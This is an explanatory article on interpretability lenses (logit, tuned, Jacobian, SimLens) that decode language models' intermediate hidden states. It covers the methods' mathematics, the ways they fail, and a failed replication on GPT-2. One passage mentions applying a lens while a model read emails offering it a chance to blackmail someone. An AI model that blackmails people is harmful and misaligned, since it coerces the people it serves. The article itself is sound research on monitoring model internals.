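The swap, a small case of representational drift, adds no information. The state (1, 2) already determined that the answer would be "cat", and anyone who knew about the swap could have worked that out from the state. The lens nevertheless gives "dog", and it will pick the wrong animal for every state whose two entries differ. In both versions of the example, the readout changes from "dog" to "cat", so the lens alone cannot show whether the later layer changed the answer or only how it was encoded.

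nostalgebraist considered the same problem on a larger scale. A model could rotate its hidden state arbitrarily at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the lens would return nonsense. To explain why training does not produce such a model, the post points to the residual connections and to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours many small changes over a few big ones. Belrose and colleagues found evidence of small steps in a consistent direction. At every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the update pointed in a direction that lowers the loss at least 95% of the time. The alignment was slight, with a cosine never above 0.05 in size, but far stronger than between random vectors of that length.

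Real layers do rotate the state to some degree. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed a matrix for each layer describing how a small change in the layer's input alters its output. In all three models studied, about 98% of the eigenvalues of these matrices, averaged over many inputs, came in complex pairs, each of which corresponds to a rotation in some plane. This is weaker evidence of drift than it may seem, because almost all the eigenvalues of a large random matrix are also complex, and the percentage doesn't reflect how large the rotations are.

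A model's own head can also miss information that a linear map recovers. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a Qwen3 model had to count the entities mentioned in a prompt. Linear probes on the hidden states at those mentions explained over 99% of the variance in the count, yet the model gave the wrong number. A mismatch in format may not be the only cause. The probes read the positions of the entities, while the head reads the last position in the prompt, which the count may never have reached. The study therefore applied the lens at both places.

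### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The version of GPT-2 in nostalgebraist's post has 48 layers and 1,600 entries per hidden state. nostalgebraist gave it part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers produced words of the right type, and by the middle of the network the model's eventual top token was usually among the leading candidates. After "an aut", an early layer predicted "oreceptor" and later layers predicted "oregressive". After "model with 175", intermediate layers predicted "million" and the final layer predicted a comma. The correct word was "billion", so the intermediate prediction was arguably closer than the final one.

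The input word disappeared from the readout much faster than nostalgebraist had expected. Before the first layer, each position decodes to its own word, as "her" did in the Calvin University demonstration. After a single layer, the readout was already closer to the final prediction, 47 layers later, than to the input. It then moved smoothly towards the final prediction.

nostalgebraist first measured closeness by KL divergence with the final distribution as the reference, which exaggerated the jump. After readers pointed this out, nostalgebraist repeated the comparison with the input as the reference and found a much smaller jump. The input word often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,257 tokens, far higher than a typical unrelated word would.

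How long the input word remained visible depended on the context. One prompt repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped just before the second "plasma". At that last position, "plasma" ranked low until the final few layers, which predicted it correctly. At the position of the first "plasma", however, the word stayed well preserved through the layers, and attention could have copied it from there. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words for this purpose, though "G" and "PT" in the other text did not fit the pattern. A word can therefore be missing from the readout at one position while the network still represents it at another.

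### Choices that change the readout

Researchers do not all compute the logit lens in the same way. Barez and colleagues give the formula $W_U h_\ell$, which has no normalisation. In the three-word example, dividing each state by the root mean square of its entries lowers "dog" from 51% to 44% at the intermediate layer and "cat" from 79% to 51% at the end. This division does not change the order of the words, but the normalisation's learned gains can. If the gains were 3 for the first entry and 1 for the second, the state (1, 2) would favour "cat".

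Every normalisation in a transformer has its own gains, so it matters which one the researcher applies. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the model's final normalisation once. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) first checks whether a state has already passed through a normalisation, and applies the corresponding one only if it has not. The plots in nostalgebraist's post show states after normalisation but before the learned gains and bias. Researchers can catch many errors by testing the lens at the last layer, where it should reproduce the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* verifies this for every prompt. The test cannot detect drift, because the last layer is the only layer where the format is right by construction.

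GPT-2's normalisation also adds a learned bias vector $b$. With $m$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of the state's entries, the logits are

$$z = W_U\, \Gamma\, \frac{h_\ell - m}{s} + W_U\, b .$$

The last term, the bias, is the same at every layer and for every prompt. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that it encodes how common each word is. Removing it raised the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training text from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the two largest versions.

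The lens adds this preference for common words to every hidden state, including early ones that don't carry it themselves. For two answers $a$ and $b'$ with unembedding rows $u_a$ and $u_{b'}$, the bias shifts the gap between their logits by $\langle u_a - u_{b'}, b\rangle$ at every layer. An early layer may then seem to favour an answer only because it is the more common word. Dropping the bias removes the shift, but then the last readout no longer matches the model's output. Models such as Qwen3 avoid this problem because their normalisation has no bias.

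The result also depends on where within a layer the residual stream is read, which can be before the attention block, between attention and the feed-forward block, or after both. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reads it before each of the two blocks to find where a model that counts letters loses the correct answer. Desai and colleagues also save each block's output, or update, before the model adds it to the stream. Decoding an update shows which tokens' scores it raises, rather than the model's intermediate prediction. Normalisation also brings small and large updates to the same scale, so the readout doesn't show how much an update contributes.

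Desai and colleagues apply the softmax only to the highest-scoring tokens, which keeps their ranking but raises their probabilities. If the softmax covered only the top two words in the example, "dog" would have 62% instead of 51%. Their percentages therefore can't be compared with those from a softmax over the full vocabulary.

GPT-2 and Gemma use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Pythia and Llama 3 use separate ones. Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters share a matrix, and those from 8 billion up do not. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, by fitting a trained readout to each layer. Sharing made the early layers harder to read, even though their states then start out in the format of the head. At the input, the readout's divergence from the final prediction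 was about 9.2 bits with a shared matrix and 7.0 bits with separate ones, and the gap closed only gradually over the early layers.

They attribute this to the output side's larger gradients, which make it dominate early in training. After the best linear alignment, the shared matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the other model's unembedding, compared with 0.53 with its embedding. The first layers therefore have to work with input vectors shaped mainly for prediction. The two OLMo versions were trained on different editions of the dataset, which may account for some of the difference, but the same pattern appeared in two other pairs of models.

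### A few very large dimensions

In many models, a few entries of the hidden state are far larger than the rest for most inputs. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied these outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models and found between 4 and 38 per model, out of several thousand dimensions. In Pythia 12B, setting the 36 outlier dimensions to zero reduced next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions made almost no difference.

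The outlier dimensions mostly promote common words. When the researchers kept only Pythia 12B's 36 outlier dimensions and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted 195 different tokens across 50,000 passages and chose "the" about 15,000 times. With the outliers removed, its predictions became more varied than normal. Five of the eight models behaved this way. In OPT 13B and Gemma 9B, removing the outliers barely affected accuracy, and Stable 12B's predictions became less varied without them.

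Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so early states lack the strong push towards common words that the head normally receives. This may help explain a result in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), where a trained readout of early layers mostly gave very common tokens but the logit lens mostly gave tokens from outside the thousand most common. The study's simpler explanation is that the lens fails to decode those layers, and that even a random choice would usually fall outside the top thousand because those tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary.

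Dimensions with large values also affect the normalisation. Suppose a state has 768 entries of typical size 1, and one of them grows to 100. The root mean square rises from 1 to about 3.7, so normalisation shrinks all the other entries by that factor. If the gap between two logits depends only on those other entries, a gap of 4 falls to about 1.1, so odds of 55 to 1 become about 3 to 1. A layer with one very large entry can therefore look much less certain than the layer next to it, even if both hold the same information about the answer.

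High similarity between hidden states can also come from a few dimensions that have little to do with the words. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few "rogue dimensions" react strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. From layer 2 to layer 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two words in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for words elsewhere. A study of drift has to control for these dimensions, as Belrose and colleagues did in Pythia 12B.

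### Failures on GPT-Neo and BLOOM

In May 2021 nostalgebraist tested the lens on more models, with between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They included GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3. The lens worked poorly there, so nostalgebraist tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer, whose update is $F_L$:

$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell))\big).$$

In the three-word example, this would repair the readout if the last layer performed the swap, because running that layer on (1, 2) gives (2, 1), which decodes to "cat". It would not help if the swap happened in an earlier layer that the lens still skips. According to nostalgebraist, the variant dramatically improved the readouts of some models. Belrose and colleagues call it only partially successful on GPT-Neo, where the readouts of the 2.7-billion-parameter version still made no sense before layer 21.

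Commenters on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* looked for the cause of the lens's failure on GPT-Neo. They noted that it gave extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last in the smaller models, and did somewhat better in the larger ones. One found that the embeddings in the 125-million-parameter model share a large constant offset. The embedding vectors have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has a length of 11, so the part that distinguishes one word from another is small. GPT-Neo uses the same matrix for its unembedding. The offset in the matrix adds the same amount to every logit and cancels in the softmax, but the offset in the state raises the logits of the same few tokens most, whatever the input. Decoding any word's embedding therefore returns the token with the longest vector, whereas in GPT-2 it almost always returns the word itself. The offset explains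 the failure at the input, but the commenters did not trace how many layers it persists through.

The lens fails differently on BLOOM, a multilingual open model. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of BLOOM's layers, the lens's top token is often the input word. In the 560-million-parameter version, the lens gives this word a very high probability at many positions. The same happens with the smallest of Meta's OPT models. A layer-by-layer plot for BLOOM may therefore mostly show how long the input word persists across layers, while the same plot for GPT-2 shows guesses about the next word.

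*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports no meaningful readouts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to about layer 33. Between roughly layers 38 and 58, the logit lens still did not reveal most of the unstated intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, though a method that corrects for the later layers began to reveal them. From about layer 62, the logit lens revealed useful ones too.

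The lens can be systematically wrong even where individual readouts look plausible. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many positions in GPT-Neo 2.7B and compared them with the model's average final prediction. For most layers, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size. Belrose and colleagues argue that such a sequence of readouts cannot represent a rational agent revising its beliefs on new evidence, because others cannot predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will shift. Someone who knew which tokens the lens underrates at a given layer could bet on them and win on average.

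## Correcting for how representations change between layers

When the logit lens returns nonsense at some layer, the hidden state may still hold the answer in directions that the language model head does not use, because representations drift between layers. Researchers correct for this drift by multiplying the hidden state by a layer-specific matrix before applying the head. The two main methods for obtaining this matrix are the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens fits the matrix so that the readout predicts the model's final output. The Jacobian lens computes it from derivatives, which measure how a change in the hidden state would alter later states. The two methods can give different words for the same hidden state, so the choice between them can affect conclusions about what a model favours at that layer.

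### The tuned lens

The logit lens in effect replaces all the later updates with zero. Belrose and colleagues replace them instead with a constant vector $b_\ell$, learned for each layer, in case the updates have an average that the head relies on. To correct for drift, they also multiply the hidden state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$. The two together form an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), which comes before the model's own head:

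$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

With the identity matrix for $A_\ell$ and zero for $b_\ell$, this is the logit lens, and training starts from there. The network itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only the map, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big],$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution for the same position and the average runs over many positions in ordinary text. Belrose and colleagues chose the model's own distribution as the target, not the word that actually comes next, so that the map has no incentive to learn things about text that the model has not learned. The map can still draw on information that the later layers ignore.

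Training each map took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65 million tokens in total. Training a full set for one model took under an hour on a server with eight GPUs. Like AdaDecode's exit heads, the maps stay small because they keep the original unembedding. Belrose and colleagues found that a new unembedding also needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

In tests on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every family, and its perplexity varied less between separately trained models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave sensible predictions in early layers too, and its average prediction was much closer to the model's average final prediction than the logit lens's was. On BLOOM, the tuned lens helped whether or not the readout also ran the model's last layer, so it corrects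 something that nostalgebraist's earlier repair does not.

A map fitted to one layer usually works on nearby layers with a small loss of accuracy. In Pythia 12B, the loss was larger between layers whose hidden states had less similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78), as we would expect if the maps correct for drift. Maps also carry over to fine-tuned models. Belrose and colleagues applied maps fitted to LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. These maps did as well as maps fitted to Vicuna itself on chat data, and were at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on general text.

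A trained readout can be accurate while relying on features the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same directions as the model. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They removed a direction by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average. They then removed each direction from the model's own hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens reads features the model uses to predict the next token. It is weaker evidence about any particular word in the readout, because the search selected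 directions by their overall effect, whatever words they affected.

How much the correction matters depends on the model and the question. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can help explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign of a significant difference in its results. The check used one random seed and only some of the layers.

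### Linear shortcuts and SimLens

A simpler correction predicts the final hidden state instead of the final probabilities. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, collected hidden states from 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, one random position in each, and fitted a matrix by ordinary linear regression:

$$A_{\ell \to m} = \arg\min_A \sum_s \big\| A\, h_\ell^{(s)} - h_m^{(s)} \big\|^2 .$$

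The matrix maps a state from layer $\ell$ directly to any later layer $m$. When $m$ is the last layer, the model's head can decode the result. Even in early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token from this readout matched the model's final top token 28 to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, its match rate was over 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's.

The difference was larger in BERT, which predicts a masked word anywhere in a sentence. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]", direct decoding at layer 12 of 24 gave "cyclist" and "emergencies". The linear shortcut at the same layer gave "2009" and other years, and the final layer gave "september" and other months. Layer 12 apparently encoded that the missing word was a date, but not which kind of date. In a manual check of 50 sentences at all layers, 85.4% of the shortcut's top five tokens fitted the sentence, compared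 with 52.8% for direct decoding.

Squared error weights all directions in the final state equally, including those that barely affect the logits, while the tuned lens's loss depends only on errors that change the predicted probabilities. The regression also has no constant term. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) replaces the full matrix with two smaller ones that pass the state through a bottleneck with 1% as many entries, so together they have about a fiftieth as many parameters.

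Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens*, avoid fitting a map at all. They run the full prompt up to layer $\ell$, discard every position except the first token and the last, and pass those two hidden states through the remaining layers:

$$[h^L_{\text{first}},\, h^L_{\text{last}}] = T_{\ell+1:L}\big([h^\ell_{\text{first}},\, h^\ell_{\text{last}}]\big),$$

where $T_{\ell+1:L}$ stands for the model's own upper layers. The last position produces the answer. The first token carries little information about the question, but many attention heads in language models put much of their weight on it, and accuracy on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell clearly without it.

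Ma and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the question sets. On ARC, SimLens did better than chance from layer 14 and matched the full model at layer 18, while the logit lens began to improve only at layer 21. A tuned lens trained on ARC reached 70.6% on ARC, comparable with SimLens, but only 52.6% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where SimLens reached 84.9%. SimLens also led in the middle layers of newer models, by 14.8 percentage points at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. At each method's best layer, the two differed by about one point at most.

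The method suits questions with a one-token answer at a known position. It also measures something different from the other lenses, because the upper layers still run and can complete a computation that was unfinished at layer $\ell$. A correct readout from layer 18 therefore shows that the last position needs no more information from the rest of the prompt, but the state at layer 18 may not have held the answer yet.

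### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say.

A small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden state at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For small enough changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in entry $i$ of the final state per unit of change in entry $j$ of the intermediate one. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and prompts:

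$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The readout applies the average to a state and decodes the result with the model's own head:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this becomes the logit lens. The default corpus has 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the training data, which is about one five-hundredth of the text used for a tuned lens. Computing the derivatives takes more work per token, though, because each prompt requires one backward pass for every entry of the hidden state. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues take derivatives of the state before the last layer instead of after it, because including that layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

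The method averages Jacobians over many texts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output words for a concept in its state with the particular way that prompt uses the concept. In a prompt that asks how many legs a spider has, a stronger "spider" component might raise the score of "eight". In most other texts, it would raise the score of "spider" and related words. Averaging keeps this general tendency and dilutes the prompt-specific effect.

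Later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before using it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier research on how models recall facts suggests that a model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", where it would be a poor guess for the next word. A method based only on the next token is therefore unlikely to detect it there. According to the review, versions of the Jacobian lens limited to effects on the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens at recovering unstated concepts, so most of the full lens's advantage comes from including later positions.

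The three-word example used for the logit lens shows how the methods differ. The logit lens decodes the hidden state (1, 2) as "dog", but the model's final answer is "cat".

| What the later layer does to every state | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two entries | "dog" | "cat" | "cat" |
| Adds (3, −1) | "dog" | "cat" | "dog" |

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both undo a swap, which is a change of format. If the later layers instead add a fixed vector (3, −1), the tuned lens learns it as the constant $b_\ell$ and so predicts the output correctly. The Jacobian lens leaves it out, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Near a reference state $h_0$, the later layers compute approximately $f(h_0) + J(h - h_0)$, and the Jacobian lens keeps only the term $Jh$. Its readout therefore omits whatever the later layers would have added regardless of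 the current state $h$. This makes the readout a worse forecast of the output, but it also means that the words in the readout come from the state itself.

### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt that requires the model to identify the planet Mars before it can answer "red". In the Jacobian lens, the top word was "color" in the earliest layers with meaningful readouts, then "Mars", then "red". This matches the order one would expect, in which the model identifies that the question is about a colour, then which planet it refers to, then that planet's colour. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards.

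The tuned lens did well by the standard of its training, because "red" is the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it picks up early signs of what kind of word will come next and then gives the most likely word of that kind. If the state at layer 38 shows that the answer is a colour, "red" is a good guess even before the model has worked out which planet it needs. "Mars" did appear in the tuned lens's ranking at some layers, but below likely outputs. The tuned lens also favoured likely outputs on other prompts. When the model read the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the Jacobian lens gave a series of related concepts, while the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence.

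If a tuned lens plot has "red" as the top prediction from layer 38, a linear map can predict "red" from the state at that layer. This does not establish that the model itself had reached that answer by then.

Regression and differentiation can give different results even in a simple linear system. Suppose a later quantity is $y = h + 2c$, where $h$ is what the current state holds and $c$ is information at an earlier word that attention will bring in later. Suppose $c$ tends to be half of $h$. A regression of $y$ on $h$ gives a slope of 2, because a high $h$ also predicts a high $c$. The derivative with $c$ held fixed is 1, which is the effect of $h$ alone. In a transformer, changing one hidden state leaves earlier positions unchanged, so the Jacobian doesn't attribute to that state the information that attention has yet to bring in from them.

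The invited review gives a related explanation, though it cannot be the whole one. A regression predicts the final state from the current one, so it captures the results of later computation. A derivative measures how the model's output would change if it represented a concept slightly more strongly, and such a tiny change is too small to set off any new computation. But in a prompt that asks for a planet's colour, the computation that turns "Mars" into "red" is already under way, so a small increase in "Mars" could well raise the score of "red". Averaging over other contexts, most of which don't ask for a colour, weakens that link.

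The review also suggests why the head's vocabulary might be useful for reading unstated concepts. If many parts of a network produce and use the concept "basketball", it helps if they all use the same direction for it. In some contexts the model outputs the word itself, so that direction must have some effect on the word's logit. Over many training steps, this may pull the shared direction towards the one that produces the word. The review presents this explanation as a best guess, and predicts that the lens will miss some concepts and return some false ones.

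### Recovering, removing and swapping concepts

To go beyond single examples, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered two-step factual questions, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelled words. A lens recovers the concept at $k$ if the word for that concept is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the lens's score combines its recovery rates for many values of $k$.

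The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on factual questions and associations but large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the researchers read the state at positions where the next token is a full stop or a line break, so an accurate prediction of that token contains no information about the concept.

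These tests put the tuned lens at a disadvantage by design, because they exclude every case where the right word is the output. They show that the tuned lens is unsuited to finding intermediate steps, but it wasn't trained to do that. Because the tests count a success at any layer, they also don't measure how many layers a concept stays visible for. The comparison with the logit lens is fairer, since neither method is trained on the output.

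Finding a word in a readout does not show that the model uses the corresponding direction. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the hidden state, and moving the state along that direction raises the token's score. For the Jacobian lens, this direction is the token's row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues removed the state's component along the direction for the intermediate concept and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output changed. On the two-step factual questions, the divergence was about twice as large with the Jacobian lens's direction as with either of the other lenses' directions.

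They also exchanged one concept for another. With $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ for the directions of the original concept and its replacement, and $V^\dagger$ for the pseudoinverse of $V$, the coordinates of the state along the two directions are $c = V^\dagger h$. The swap exchanges the two coordinates and leaves the rest of the state alone:

$$h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big).$$

If the model uses these directions, replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction should change the number of legs it gives from 8 to 6. In all three Claude models tested, such swaps changed the output to the matching answer considerably more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other two methods. Barez and colleagues list usefulness for intervention among the main differences between the methods.

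These results are compatible with the finding that directions important to the tuned lens are also important to the model, because the two studies examined different directions. Belrose and colleagues looked for those with the most influence on the next-token prediction as a whole, while Gurnee and colleagues took the direction for one named concept that the model was not about to output. A lens can depend on the right information overall and still map parts of it to the wrong words.

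The order reversed when the measure was agreement with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence from the output than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because, they argue, the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal the computation behind it. But it is a drawback for someone who wants to know which of two answers a model will give.

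### What the tuned lens gains in early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where none of the three lenses gives meaningful words, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues traced this advantage to the tuned lens's constant term, $b_\ell$. When they removed it and kept the matrix, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell almost to zero, because training had barely changed the matrix from its initial value, the identity.

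The constant is the same for every prompt, so the improvement does not come from information in the prompt. A constant can adjust the readout for how common each token is in general, and this alone lowers the average divergence from the final prediction. This explanation fits the earlier finding that trained readouts of early layers mostly return very common words.

The constant can make an early layer seem to favour the same answer on every prompt, as can the bias in GPT-2's final normalisation. A researcher can check for this by removing the constant and seeing whether the preference remains, or by comparing the same layer on two prompts that should lead to different answers.

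The Jacobian lens finds concepts in the middle layers that the logit lens misses. In these layers, the cosine similarity between the directions that the two lenses assign to tokens rose quickly from almost zero to about 0.7. The tuned lens continued to give the model's eventual output in the layers above, until all three lenses gave the next token in the last few layers.

### What the average keeps and what it loses

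Two mathematical studies disagree about why an average of derivatives should produce sensible words. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect the Jacobian lens to regression. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and later final states as a function of the hidden state $h$. If hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

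$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\, \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. On this view, the Jacobian lens approximates a regression on the model's later states. Errors arise because the later layers are not linear and because hidden states are not exactly Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors grew with distance from the last layer, which would explain why early readouts fail.

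The equality does not hold exactly for the tuned lens, or the two lenses would be unlikely to give "Mars" and "red" for the same state. The tuned lens predicts the next token at the same position, while Yan and colleagues' regression predicts an average over all later positions. Their formula also treats the later states as a function of one hidden state, although those states depend on other positions too. Regression and differentiation then give different slopes even for Gaussian data, as the example with $y = h + 2c$ shows.

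Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the Gaussian assumption itself, because hidden states contain a few entries that are far larger than the rest. They also point out that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Their explanation starts from what averaging does to a direction $v$ in the hidden state. The strength of its effect in the averaged matrix is a product of three factors:

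$$\|J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\; \rho_\tau(v)\; a(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final states. The factors $\rho_\tau(v)$ and $\rho_c(v)$ both lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau(v)$ measures how constant the effect stays from one later position to the next, and $\rho_c(v)$ measures how similar it is across contexts. Suppose a change along one direction always moves the final state by +2, while a change along another moves it by +5 in half of all contexts and by −5 in the other half. The first effect averages to +2 across contexts and the second averages to 0, although the second is larger in any single context.

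A document's topic would probably score high on both kinds of consistency, but the grammatical role of the next word would score low on $\rho_\tau$ because it changes from position to position. Ostrow and colleagues found that in four open models, the strongest directions of the Jacobian lens scored higher than random directions on all three factors. Three standard methods for finding important directions, including principal component analysis, ordered directions by these factors much less cleanly than the lens did.

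Their result also means that a concept can be missing from the readout because the model uses it differently in different contexts. The formula does not depend on how much of a hidden state's variation a direction accounts for, so the lens can leave out most of the state, possibly including facts that bear on the model's choice between two answers.

Both studies suggest that a plain average of the Jacobians can be improved on. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size, and that these pairs lie either close together or at a few positions with wide influence. When they fitted lenses to Qwen3-8B using only the strongest 20% of pairs, the average number of layer-and-position cells with an intermediate concept in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1 across six tasks, though it fell slightly on two-step factual questions. They expected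 that leaving out each position's effect on itself would isolate the unstated concepts, but recovery of those concepts fell to 15.0. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and combines the eight matrices with fitted weights. This keeps some of the differences between contexts that a single average removes.

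Gurnee and colleagues found that most choices in fitting the lens made little difference in Sonnet 4.5, including which text they used and whether attention weights could change. A lens fitted on ten prompts recovered concepts better than both other lenses, and more data brought modest gains. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used only 100 sequences to refit a lens for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, because the published one came from the base model.

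The restriction to single tokens is harder to remove. When a model read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, the Jacobian lens could show the idea only as fragments such as "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens with a vocabulary of about 12,700 whole words. For each word, they averaged the model's hidden states at the ends of passages that the word would naturally continue, then computed the direction that best separates this average from the averages for other words. The template lens found "blackmail", but in early layers it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Because both lenses rely on correlation, this supports the view that the skipping comes from fitting to what the model is about to say, not from a detail of the tuned lens's training.

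### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 found no advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. The experimenter fitted the Jacobian lens to the 124-million and 355-million-parameter versions, then used 60 new prompts to compare how highly each lens ranked the model's final top prediction. In the smaller model, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers before the last. In the larger one, the Jacobian lens did better at only 1 of 23, where the median ranks were around 220 and differed by about one place.

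Its early readouts were far off, with a median rank in the thousands in the smaller model, compared with 1 to 43 for the logit lens.

A programming error is an unlikely cause. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J_\ell$. The derivatives also matched direct measurements on the network to within about one part in a million.

This first result is consistent with the original research. Gurnee and colleagues rank their lens last at recovering the model's next token, behind the logit lens through most of the network. The logit lens is also unusually strong on GPT-2.

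The experimenter also tested more directly whether the Jacobian lens reveals what a model is disposed to say later, by comparing how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five places ahead. At layer 9 of the smaller model, the Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, and a gap of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability. In the larger model, the gap grew from 5.0 nats one token ahead to 7.3 nats five tokens ahead, but it should have shrunk if the Jacobian lens had an advantage at predicting later tokens.

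The test has weaknesses. Fitting a Jacobian lens does not ensure that its probabilities are realistic, and a measure in nats penalizes confident errors heavily. Many of the next five words in ordinary text are also common function words, which the lens was not designed to find. Even so, a gap this large counts against using the lens to predict later words in GPT-2.

The small fitting sets are probably not the main explanation. The experimenter increased the number of sequences from 30 to 150, and the results barely changed. Ten sequences were enough for Sonnet 4.5, and the invited review reports that 25 were enough to replicate the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. The Sonnet and Qwen results aren't conclusive for GPT-2, because a model with more extreme values in its hidden states may need more data for a stable average.

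There is some evidence of that kind of distortion. Leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the average improved the mean early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, whereas similar exclusions made no meaningful difference in Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2's hidden states at the first position are known to contain very large entries, and a few extreme Jacobians can dominate a mean. Even with this change, the lens was still much worse than the logit lens.

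The experimenter also found that average rank can make a lens look better than it is. After setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ to zero, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine fillers, such as commas and spaces. Such tokens are often the right answer, so a readout can get a good average rank even if it doesn't depend on the prompt.

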